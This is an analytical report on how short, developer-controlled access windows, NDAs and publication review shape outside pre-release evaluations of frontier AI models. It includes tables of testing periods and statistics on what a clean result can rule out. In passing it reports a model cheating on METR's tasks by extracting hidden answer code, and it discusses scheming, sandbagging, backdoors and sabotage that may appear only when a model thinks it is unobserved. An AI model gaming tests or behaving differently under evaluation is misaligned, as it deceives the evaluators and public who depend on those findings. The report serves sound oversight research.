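# How short and revocable access affects what outside AI evaluators find

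## What outside evaluators are given and who sets the terms

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a pathogen or break into a computer network, and for tendencies to deceive or disobey. Since 2023 some of these companies have also let outside organisations run their own tests. Governments, customers and the public have few other independent checks on a model they cannot yet use, so they rely heavily on what these outside evaluators report.

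A weakness of this arrangement is that nobody can test a model before release without the developer's permission. The developer picks the evaluator, supplies a version of the model, decides when access starts and ends, and often has a say in what the evaluator may publish. It can also decline to invite the same evaluator again. Whether these powers make findings shallower or more favorable to the developer depends partly on how such an evaluation works in practice.

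### The evaluators and their money

A handful of organisations do most of this work. METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on their own and studies whether developers could lose control of them. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that nobody gave them. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is its US counterpart. SecureBio is a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic biological risk. Transluce is a nonprofit that builds tools for examining how models behave.

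Taxpayers fund the UK institute and CAISI. Donations from foundations and individuals fund METR, which also receives money from the UK institute and has a small contract with the European AI Office. METR takes no money from AI companies and bars donations from employees of the leading ones. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months, so it does not need developers' fees to survive. Payment arrangements for the other evaluators vary by engagement. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that the company offers payment to all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that no payment depends on the result. It does not name those who accept.

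Evaluators need access to models as well as money. METR uses large amounts of free model time from the companies it assesses, and OpenAI counts free usage credits as a form of compensation. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, gave free model access as one example when she wrote that the organisation is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

This makes the usual labels harder to apply. In a first-party evaluation, the developer tests its own model. A second-party evaluator has a tie to one side. In other industries it is usually a customer inspecting a supplier, but in AI it is more often a contractor the developer hires. A third-party evaluator is independent of both the developer and its customers. Developers and evaluators generally describe the work of the six organisations above as third-party. But in the contract excerpts OpenAI has published, the evaluator is a "Supplier" performing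 "Services", which is second-party language. METR uses its own methods and receives no fee but works under the developer's contract, so it falls somewhere between second-party and third-party.

### One evaluation from invitation to publication

On June 26, 2026, METR (2026) published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model. The evaluation is a good case to follow because METR was unusually candid about its terms.

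The developer first decides whether to have an outside evaluation at all, and who will do it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that participation was voluntary and concentrated among a few developers at the end of 2025, and that evaluators typically worked under one-off confidential contracts. Of the 15 evaluation reports listed in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, 12 are labeled "Partnership". The three labeled "No company involvement" all concern models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which publish their models for anyone to download. METR sometimes tests models without the developer's involvement, but only after release.

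METR worked under what it calls a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI has published excerpts, which it describes as illustrative, that suggest what such agreements contain. The evaluator may use its results for research and academic publication if the use is non-commercial, discloses no confidential information, and has OpenAI's prior written approval. "Confidential Information" includes the outputs of any model not yet available to the public, the evaluator's own work based on those outputs, and the terms of the agreement itself.

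The excerpts define a non-public model by its status on the day the evaluator proposes to publish, and they count individual versions and snapshots separately. OpenAI therefore gives up control of results about a version when it releases that version, but keeps control of results from an early checkpoint or a variant it never ships. One excerpt lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. Evaluators also have their own secrecy practices. METR (2026) explains that only the researchers directly involved know which developer and which unreleased model they are working on, and that they use codenames when they discuss it. If a developer narrowed or cancelled an evaluation, there could easily be no public record of it.

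OpenAI then decided what METR would test. It supplied the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safety restraints, both through an interface on OpenAI's servers. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text it produces before answering. OpenAI also provided a setup guide for its coding software and answered a risk questionnaire. This was much more than evaluators once received. METR's predecessor, ARC Evals, tested early versions of GPT-4 in 2023 but never had access to the version OpenAI deployed. According to the passage quoted in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, the deployed version had a longer context length and better problem-solving, both relevant to what had limited the earlier versions.

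METR chose the tests. It ran its standard suite of software tasks to measure the model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same setup, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Scoring cheating as failure, as METR normally does, gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and excluding those runs gave 71 hours (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours). METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

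METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it. Its remarks on the model's conduct also drew partly on internal incidents that OpenAI had chosen to report. METR was open about the basis for its conclusion, which isn't necessarily wrong, but it relied heavily on OpenAI's information after its own measurement failed.

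Once METR had drafted its post, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve it. METR explains in a footnote that it had an "informal understanding" that the review would look for confidential material and would not extend to conclusions about safety, and that it changed no conclusion, takeaway or tone as a result. It adds that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR put the same notice on its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. OpenAI describes the purpose of review a little more broadly, as ensuring confidentiality and "factual accuracy", and a disagreement about how dangerous a model is could plausibly count as a question of factual accuracy.

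Lastly, the developer decides what to say in the system card, the document it publishes about a model's tests and known risks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) summarises SecureBio's work in OpenAI's own words. According to the card, SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints and a railfree version with the biological content filters off, and found the highest scores to date on several expert-level biology tests. OpenAI published this result even though it was unflattering. But Brundage and colleagues found that system cards often omit the methods behind outside tests, and that developers sometimes leave out the evaluators' names.

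### Model access, information and time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides outside evaluators' access into model access, information about the model, and time.

Model access runs from black-box to white-box. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word, or some of its internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer). White-box access gives a full view of the internals and the ability to retrain the model freely. The boundaries are not settled. Charnock and colleagues class chain-of-thought access as black-box, but Brundage and colleagues class it as grey-box, so METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol could be called either. *Securing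 External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) adds a further level, at which evaluators can run any process they like on the model without holding a copy of it.

Most outside evaluation has been black-box. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had piloted white-box access on a closed model. Black-box evaluators have to rely on sampling outputs, which cannot cover the vast range of possible inputs and has proved unreliable for finding backdoors, hidden triggers that switch a model's behaviour.

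Information means what the developer discloses about its training data, deployment plans, internal test results and safeguards. Evaluators who know the internal results can see where their own differ and ask why. Time means how long access lasts, which has often been measured in days.

These three can offset one another a little. Access to word probabilities, for example, makes measurements less noisy, so evaluators need fewer runs and can work faster. But Charnock and colleagues argue that they are not substitutes. A hidden backdoor is very hard to find from outputs alone, even for someone who has all the training data, and a large set of internal documents is of little use to a team with no time to read it. A developer can therefore provide plenty of one and still leave the evaluation weak. Developers often have good reasons to hold back, since deeper access makes a model easier to steal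 or reverse-engineer, and supervising evaluators takes staff time.

### Shallow findings and favourable findings

Critics of these arrangements tend to conflate two complaints. A finding is *shallow* when it rests on quick or standard tests and leaves harder-to-find problems unexamined. It is *favourable* when it makes the model or the developer's practices look safer than the full evidence would. A finding can be one without the other. An evaluator with only three days can honestly report that it ruled out very little, which is shallow but not favourable. Deep work from a three-month evaluation can become favourable if the developer removes the most damaging part.

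Shallow testing often produces favourable results because a test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but not that it is unable to. A negative result shows only that this team, with these prompts and tools, did not get the model to do it. OpenAI accordingly describes its own results and those of its outside partners as a lower bound on what the model can do. Suppose that a model shows a dangerous behaviour in one run out of 500. A team with time for 100 runs has about an 18% chance of seeing it at least once; with 1,000 runs, the chance is about 86%. If the behaviour does not appear, the result is a false negative, and the report makes the model look safer than it is.

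Careless scoring can do the same. One of OpenAI's internal biology tests has a warning threshold of 80%. An earlier model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 65% before any adjustment for questions it declined to answer, and 83.8% if OpenAI counted those refusals as correct. Its real ability lay between the two. An evaluator who reported only the raw score would have placed the model well below the threshold, even though that score reflected the model's refusals as well as its knowledge.

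Charnock and colleagues note that more time also reduces false positives, because evaluators can rerun tests and learn enough context to interpret the results properly. Such errors could be large. With GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, a team that never looked for cheating would have reported a time horizon of more than 270 hours. But false alarms seem less likely to last than missed dangers, because the developer sees the draft and has a strong reason to look for mistakes that make its model seem dangerous. Nobody has a similar reason to recheck a result that missed a danger.

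### Three routes from access to findings

The terms of access could distort findings by limiting evaluators' time, making them afraid of losing access, or restricting what they can publish. Testing for each effect requires a different kind of evidence.

Too little *time* mainly makes findings shallow, and favourable findings are a by-product of that. The clearest test would be to give equally skilled teams the same checkpoint for different periods and compare what they found. Without such a test, useful evidence would include evaluators' lists of the tests they had to drop, and flaws discovered after release that were already present in the version tested. Flaws discovered after release need careful interpretation, because the released model may differ from the checkpoint and thousands of users will find things that no small team would have found, however long it had.

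*Fear of losing access* would affect an evaluator's judgement about which questions to pursue, how to word a doubtful result, and whether to publish at all. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding, but this dependence shows only a motive. Proof that a developer had cut off a critic would show that the threat was real, but not that anyone had softened a report because of it. Evidence of softening could come from comparing reports on the same system by evaluators who do and don't depend on the developer, comparing drafts with final versions, or running an experiment that changes who chooses and pays the evaluator. This route is the hardest to document because evaluators who hold back leave little evidence of it and may not notice they are doing it.

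*Control of publication* changes what readers learn but not what the evaluator knows. Evidence of its effect would be a full report alongside its published version, a count of evaluations that were never published, or testimony from people who went through review. METR's footnote is such testimony, and it counts against the suspicion in that one case. But it appeared in a post that OpenAI had to approve. A company trying to hide its control over publication is unlikely to have approved a paragraph describing it, but readers cannot know what an evaluator with a worse experience would have been free to tell them.

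## How much time evaluators have had before releases

Time is the easiest of these routes to document, because developers and evaluators sometimes publish dates. An evaluator's access window is the period during which it can use a model for its assessment. If developers or evaluators publish the window's length at all, they usually do so in one sentence of a system card or an evaluator's report.

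In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the Substack writer miclchen collected these sentences for models from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, did the research; miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, and advises readers who need verified information to check the originals. Most entries quote the document behind them. One entry, for GPT-4.5, also has separate support. According to the quoted system card, OpenAI gave METR an earlier checkpoint of the model for seven days, and METR wrote in its own report that it received that checkpoint a week before release.

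METR (2026) reports that it had 10 business days with Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released on September 1, 2026, and 10 business days with Claude Opus 5.5, released later that month. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reproduces METR's account of its time with that model. The UK AI Security Institute apparently had no time with Mythos 5.1 before its release. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, described this as the first time the institute had no part in pre-release evaluations of an Anthropic model.

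| Model and release | Outside evaluator | Published window | Weekdays (converted, ignoring holidays) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Experts recruited by OpenAI | Recruiting began about seven months before launch; length of access not stated | Unknown | System card, quoted by miclchen |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Several outside groups | "A number of weeks" | Unknown | Google's technical report, quoted by miclchen |
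| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside testers as a group | Early March to launch on May 13 (inferred) | About 50 at most | System card, quoted by miclchen |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | August 28 to September 9 | 9 | METR's report, quoted by miclchen |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | September 3 to 9 | 5 | METR's report, quoted by miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | About 5 | METR's report, quoted by miclchen |
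| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 | System card, quoted by miclchen; METR |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (system card) or three weeks (METR) | 11 to 15 | Both documents, quoted by miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work; first checkpoint four weeks before release | About 15 of work; up to 20 of access | METR's report, quoted by miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK institute and Apollo Research | Less than a week | 5 at most | Charnock and colleagues; miclchen |
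| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 9 or 10 | METR's report, quoted by miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days from November 13 | 6 to 8 | System card, quoted by miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week | 5 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days | 3 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | 5 | miclchen |
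| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | April 2 to 9 | 6 | System card, quoted by miclchen |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | 10 | METR; Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK institute | Reportedly none | 0 | Kelly |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | 10 | METR |

Named evaluators most often had about one working week. The longest period was METR's three weeks on GPT-5, and the shortest, apart from the reported exclusion, was the UK institute's three working days on Claude Opus 4.6. The two figures for o3 may describe the same period, since three weeks contain 15 working days. If OpenAI meant calendar days, METR's figure is about a week longer.

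### The Financial Times report of April 2025

The Financial Times reported on April 11, 2025 that OpenAI had cut testing time from months to days. According to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, who said that OpenAI had recently given its own staff and outside groups just days for evaluations and that testing had become less thorough. A current tester quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* objected, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* names o3 as the model under test and contrasts it with GPT-4, which had six months of testing.

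The complaint also concerned the kind of testing OpenAI did. It had committed to specialised tests of whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. These tests can require outside experts and fine-tuning (further training) on custom data. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this work only on older, less capable models. The Decoder adds that the safety report for o3-mini gave a result for a fine-tuned version of the older GPT-4o, but none for fine-tuned versions of newer models.

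OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A former employee had criticized OpenAI for testing checkpoints instead of finished models, and the company answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final versions. It also said there was no standard requirement for fine-tuning tests, and that it followed best practices and documented them. When Obsolete, another publication, asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. In these accounts, OpenAI does not deny that testing had become shorter.

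The published testing periods only partly support the comparison between six months for GPT-4 and "days" for o3. The six months seem to describe the whole testing effort, not the time any one evaluator had. OpenAI says in the system card, as quoted by miclchen, that it began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, but does not say how long each could use the model. For o3, METR had at least 15 days, more than the newspaper's "days" suggests, though METR itself wrote that it had "only three weeks". Other testers may have had far less. The eight insiders' accounts are good evidence that people working on these models felt pressed for time in early 2025, but weaker evidence of how much testing time was cut, because the comparison sets the whole GPT-4 programme against individual assignments for o3.

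### The yardstick of 20 business days

For comparison, two documents from 2025 mention windows of at least 20 business days, or four working weeks, though neither sets this as a minimum for every case. One is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they will comply with the EU's AI Act. The other is AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations.

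miclchen quotes the Code as calling this period "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". The word "most" allows shorter evaluations for some risks or methods. AEF-1 says that 20 business days are "often necessary" for the stages of an evaluation "when assessing substantially novel systems", so its estimate doesn't cover minor updates. Charnock and colleagues write at one point that the Code "requires" 20 days for most evaluations, which is stronger than the wording miclchen quotes.

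No published window for a named evaluator clearly reaches the 20-weekday yardstick. METR's work on GPT-5 comes closest. METR received its first checkpoint on July 10, 2025, exactly 20 weekdays before OpenAI released the model on August 7. But it shared preliminary results on August 1, and miclchen could not establish whether METR's access continued until release. METR's windows for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 were half as long as the yardstick, and the UK institute had only three days on Opus 4.6. Windows from before 2025 also fall short, but nobody had set this yardstick then.

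Anthropic lists the Code among the rules its compliance framework covers, so the standard is relevant to Mythos 5.1, but a shortfall isn't necessarily a breach. The company could argue that 10 days was enough for a model whose AI research abilities it judged comparable to those of the earlier Mythos 5. However, METR found that Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than Anthropic's earlier models on one AI research task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, which suggests that the update was not so minor. METR also warned that Anthropic might have trained the models specifically for such tasks. It is hard to know how novel a model is, and so how long to spend on it, until someone has tested it.

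Giving evaluators 20 business days also has drawbacks. A longer window takes up more staff time and may delay the release, as Charnock and colleagues note. The model may also change so much in that time that the evaluator's version no longer represents the one the public gets.

### Days, effort and changing models

Published testing periods are not all in the same units. The UK institute's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 began on November 13, 2025 and lasted "8 days". Testing ended on November 20 if those were calendar days, or on November 24, the day Anthropic released the model, if they were working days. miclchen counts September 3 to 9 as six days for o1-preview, which leaves out the first or last day, but counts April 2 to 9 as eight days for GPT-5.5, which includes both. SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5 included a weekend and Good Friday, so a team keeping ordinary office hours would have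 had five working days.

Evaluators may also spend only part of their access period on tests. CAISI's one-week window for Opus 4.5 included "at least 2–3 days of red-teaming", meaning deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 12 days before launch, but had less than 12 days for testing and gave no formal assessment.

The length of an access period also doesn't show how many people did the work. Microsoft's red team spent several weeks on versions of GPT-5 with more than 70 experts. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, not an independent evaluator, and a small nonprofit could do far less in the same number of weeks. Charnock and colleagues have to assume constant staffing when they compare short and long access periods.

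Time with the model can also be a minor part of an assessment. METR based its judgement of Mythos 5.1 primarily on what it already knew about earlier models and trends, and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It used its 10 business days with the model to run three sets of tests that complemented this evidence. For Opus 5.5, it ran five tasks in the same amount of time. More time would have allowed more tests, but would not by itself have let METR check Anthropic's figures.

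The model can also change during the access period. SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5 covered two checkpoints, and Apollo received a second checkpoint of Opus 4.6 two days after the first. Anthropic also gives outside evaluators versions of a model with its training against harmful behaviour, versions without it, or both. Two evaluators of the same model may therefore have tested different versions.

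Safeguards can also change late. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK institute examined GPT-5.5 but could not properly test the final configuration of its safeguards. OpenAI said that its outside red-teaming campaigns had confirmed that this configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak (a trick for getting past a model's safeguards).

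Earlier access does not fully solve this problem, because the evaluator may have to test an unfinished model. METR (2026) dates its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 to September 23, almost seven weeks before Anthropic released the model on November 9. Anthropic had plenty of time to act on the observations, but METR had tested an early snapshot. To give an evaluator more time with the finished model, the developer would need to delay its release.

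### Missing windows and the direction of change

Many evaluations have no published length. In June 2026, METR's posts on two major models, Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, described its access without saying how long it lasted. Time was evidently a constraint on the Mythos 5 evaluation, since METR (2026) reported using a minimal set of tasks for a quick estimate of the most the model could do, and said that a more confident assessment would require more time, evaluations and information. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on outside evaluations by the UK institute and Apollo Research, which shows that such testing continued into the GPT-6 series but not how long evaluators typically get.

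The published access lengths may be unrepresentative, as miclchen warns, and the direction of any bias is unclear. Developers have more reason to publish a generous window than an embarrassingly short one, but evaluators have reason to mention a short window because it explains the limits of their results, as METR did when it wrote of "only three weeks" with o3. METR also accounts for about half of the table, so the table may reflect the experience of one well-established organisation more than that of the field.

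The fairest way to look for a trend is to follow one evaluator's access to one developer's models. METR's windows with OpenAI grew from about one working week for o1-preview and GPT-4.5 to two or three for o3 and three for GPT-5, then fell to two for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. With Anthropic, METR's windows grew from roughly one week for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to two weeks in September 2026. The UK institute's access to Anthropic's models shrank from about a week for Sonnet 4.5 and slightly more for Opus 4.5 to three working days for Opus 4.6 and reportedly none for Mythos 5.1. The Mythos 5.2 system card does include testing by the institute, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

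These samples are small and cover different kinds of model. Evaluators can also get less done in a window of the same stated length. METR's summary on Opus 5.5 appeared on September 22, 2026, and its observations on Mythos 5.2 date from the following day. If the two testing periods overlapped, METR had to divide its staff between them, and 10 business days per model allowed less work than 10 days spent on one model alone.

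The record cannot show whether evaluators across the industry have been getting more or less time. METR generally had more time in late 2025 and 2026 than in early 2025, while the UK institute's time with Anthropic's models fell, at least until Mythos 5.2. The claim of a long decline since GPT-4 relies mostly on the Financial Times's sources, because OpenAI did not publish how long any outside tester had with that model.

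## What a short window leaves undiscovered

A team will usually find more in 20 days than in five, but how much more depends on how hard the model's problems are to find. The short windows common before releases do little harm if the important problems are easy to spot, because evaluators will catch most of them in the first week. When problems are rare or hard to elicit, most will be found late in an evaluation or after the model's release.

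### A simple model of discovery

Suppose that a model has a particular flaw and that a team looking for it is equally likely to come across it on any working day. Let λ (lambda) be the rate of discovery per working day. The probability that the team finds the flaw within t days is

1 − exp(−λt)

Here exp(−λt) is the probability of finding nothing, which falls by the same proportion every day.

Suppose a model has an obvious flaw with a λ of 0.5, which takes a team two days of testing to find on average, and a subtle flaw with a λ of 0.02, which takes 50 days. Suppose also that the team loses its first two days to set-up, such as getting its software to work with the developer's interface.

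| Access window (working days) | Days left for testing | Chance of finding the obvious flaw | Chance of finding the subtle flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 39% | 2% |
| 5 | 3 | 78% | 6% |
| 10 | 8 | 98% | 15% |
| 20 | 18 | Over 99.9% | 30% |

Extending access from five days to 20 makes the team about five times as likely to find the subtle flaw. Set-up takes two days either way, so the team gets six times as much testing time, 18 days instead of three. It will still probably miss the flaw. It would need about 35 days of testing for an even chance of finding it and 150 days for a 95% chance, far more than any evaluator is known to have had before a release.

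The same figures show how much a clean report should change a reader's estimate that a flaw exists. Suppose the reader starts at 50%. If a five-day evaluation finds nothing, the reader should lower that to about 18% for the obvious flaw, but only to just under 49% for the subtle one. If a twenty-day evaluation found nothing, the estimate for the subtle flaw would fall to 41%.

Nobody knows λ for real flaws, and it is unlikely to stay constant. Some flaws only show up in a purpose-built test, so λ is zero until someone has built it. If building the test takes eight days and λ is 0.1 after that, a five-day window has no chance of finding the flaw, while a 20-day window has about a 70% chance. For flaws like this, the simple formula overstates the chance of discovery in a short window. But a sensible team looks in the likeliest places first and may run out of ideas, so its third week could be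 less productive than its first. For a backdoor that no feasible number of prompts would trigger, λ stays at zero, and extra days don't help without deeper access.

The formula also assumes that evaluators recognise a flaw as soon as they see it, but they may need days to work out whether strange behaviour comes from the model or from a bug in the test.

### How much a clean result can rule out

Some behaviours appear only occasionally, so evaluators run many tests and count how often they occur. If a behaviour occurs in a proportion p of runs, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly exp(−np) when p is small. This falls to 5% when np is about 3. An evaluator who never sees the behaviour in n runs can say with 95% confidence that its rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. At that confidence level, 100 runs without the behaviour rule out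 rates above about 3%, and ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs.

A short window limits the number of test runs, and so does a rate limit, which caps how much an evaluator can use the model in a given time. If each run takes two hours and the developer allows ten at once, day and night, the evaluator can complete 120 runs a day. Three days of testing give 360 runs, enough to rule out failure rates above about 0.8% if no run fails. Eighteen days give 2,160 runs and lower that limit to about 0.14%. A summary could truthfully describe either result as "no instances found", but if the released model then handled a million similar tasks a day, the first result would be compatible with more than 8,000 failures a day and the second with about 1,400.

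Charnock and colleagues warn that rate limits on publicly available models can stop evaluators from getting statistically significant results. Doubling the rate limit would help with this problem as much as doubling the days of testing.

The rule of three applies only to the conditions the evaluator tested. Three hundred runs of one scenario provide little evidence about other scenarios, and none about a model that behaves differently when it suspects a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave similar warnings about its three-day test of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic published in the model's system card. AISI found no case of the model sabotaging AI safety research, but cautioned that the model might do so extremely rarely, or only when it was confident of not being caught, and that AISI had tried a limited number of scenarios.

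Evaluators testing for dangerous capabilities look for successes, but they often give the model only a few attempts at each task. If a model fails a task in five independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 45% (the exact 95% upper confidence bound). Even that figure assumes the evaluator gave the model a fair chance to succeed.

### Elicitation and measured capability

Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines the target as the capabilities that a motivated bad actor could probably reach with a comparable amount of extra work, such as better prompts, further training or more computing power. It adds that evaluators have no clear stopping point, because the score can always be improved. An evaluator whose access ends after a week has to stop then, even if the score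 is still rising.

An evaluator's skill at elicitation can affect results more than the choice of model. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 METR finding that, on some agentic tasks, changing the elicitation affected results much more than changing the model version. More recent experiments have measured the effects of computing budget, tools and expert effort.

The largest of these involves the computing budget, which is measured in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models the same software and let them use 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, often far more than published tests allow. The models were tested on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. They made five attempts at each task while being told whether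 their submitted answers were right, and five without being told. The researchers also used existing results from two sets of cybersecurity tests, bringing the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks.

The larger budget added an average of 11.7 percentage points over the usual one on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many fields. The gains varied widely, and the FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems. The larger budget added only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a software test, and HealthBench, a medical one.

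The gain on SWE-Bench Pro was small partly because published tests already allow up to about 16 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%. An evaluator who set a low token budget on such a test could therefore miss a lot, but raising an already generous budget would add little. On HealthBench, performance levelled off within the usual budget of only 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

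One reason to discount these gains somewhat is that McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions per attempt and gave credit if any was correct, even if the model later abandoned the right answer. Counting only the first or last submission lowered success rates on most benchmarks, but larger budgets still helped. And if an attacker can retry a dangerous task, a single success may be enough.

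The effect was clearest in cybersecurity. All ten models that took one set of tasks were still improving at the maximum of 50 million tokens. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that about 8% of its tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI security risks, had worked with AISI and saw similar gains on its own tests. There were enough runs to show the trend but too few to estimate the success rates precisely.

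A small token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, because models need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. This lowers estimates of how long a task a model can complete. AISI estimated the length of cyber task that the best models complete 80% of the time. The estimate was roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens and roughly 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra budget than older ones, so an evaluator who keeps using the same small budget will underestimate each new generation by more than the last.

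None of these experiments varied how many days a team had, so they do not directly measure what evaluators miss in a short window. But evaluators need time to use a large budget. Five attempts at each of AISI's 71 cyber tasks would cost around $3,550, at its reported average of about $10 per attempt. That is a small fraction of the $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate for an assessment lasting several weeks to a few months.

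Rate limits could be a bigger problem. If every attempt used its full 50 million tokens, the set would need almost 18 billion. At 10 million tokens a minute, that would take about 30 hours of continuous running. At 1 million a minute, it would take more than 12 days, too long for a week of access. These are upper limits because many attempts stop early, but a developer could easily make an affordable test impossible to finish by lowering the rate limit, even without shortening the window.

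Results also depend on the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it instructions, memory and ways to act. On one automated test of AI research skills, Claude Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with Anthropic's standard one. Anthropic ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex on a benchmark of command-line tasks, where it scored 57.5% with a general-purpose scaffold and 64.7% with OpenAI's own. Developers can refine scaffolds for months, but an outside team with a week will probably use one it already has.

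The evidence on expert effort is more suggestive. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) opened two hacking contests to AI entries, hoping that outsiders competing for prizes would get better performance from the models. The AI teams reached the top 5% in a contest of 400 teams and the top 10% in one of 8,000, for a total of $7,500 in prize money. These results are impressive for the price, but contest rankings alone cannot show how much capability a small in-house team would have missed with the same models.

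### Ready-made tests and lost days

Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators given one to three weeks mostly rely on public benchmarks, shared prompts and basic attempts to make the model misbehave. They usually lack time to design new tests, adapt old ones, build scaffolds or repeat tests that went wrong, so they tend to find the obvious problems. Brundage and colleagues similarly expect an assessment of a few weeks to catch dangerous capabilities that appear under standard methods, but not those that need sophisticated elicitation. They would allow months to reproduce a sample of the developer's own tests or to investigate whether a model is deliberately underperforming.

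These are expert opinions, and several of the experts work for organisations that would benefit from longer access. Their reasoning is still sound, and there is evidence that ready-made tests are becoming too easy. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its set of narrow cyber tests, even with only 2.5 million tokens. The longest of those tasks would take a person 12 hours, so AISI could not use the set to find the limit of the models' abilities. Anthropic had the same problem when Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of all the company's cyber tests. Evaluators can build harder tests between releases, but they have to guess how good the next model will be.

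Evaluators also lose time to technical problems. Brundage and colleagues list interface bugs that appear only after hours of running, very large models that time out, and new reasoning settings that arrive without warning. Some providers substitute a weaker or compressed model without saying so when their servers are overloaded. Others update the model during the evaluation, which can invalidate all the evaluator's earlier work. Outsiders often cannot tell that the model has changed.

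Such problems matter most when the window is short. In the invented example, losing one more day would cut a five-day team's chance of finding the obvious flaw from 78% to 63%, while a 20-day team's chance would barely change.

### Why Apollo Research gave no assessment of Claude Opus 4.6

Even a well-prepared team cannot plan for everything a new model will do. Apollo Research had less than 12 days to test Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026, as miclchen notes.

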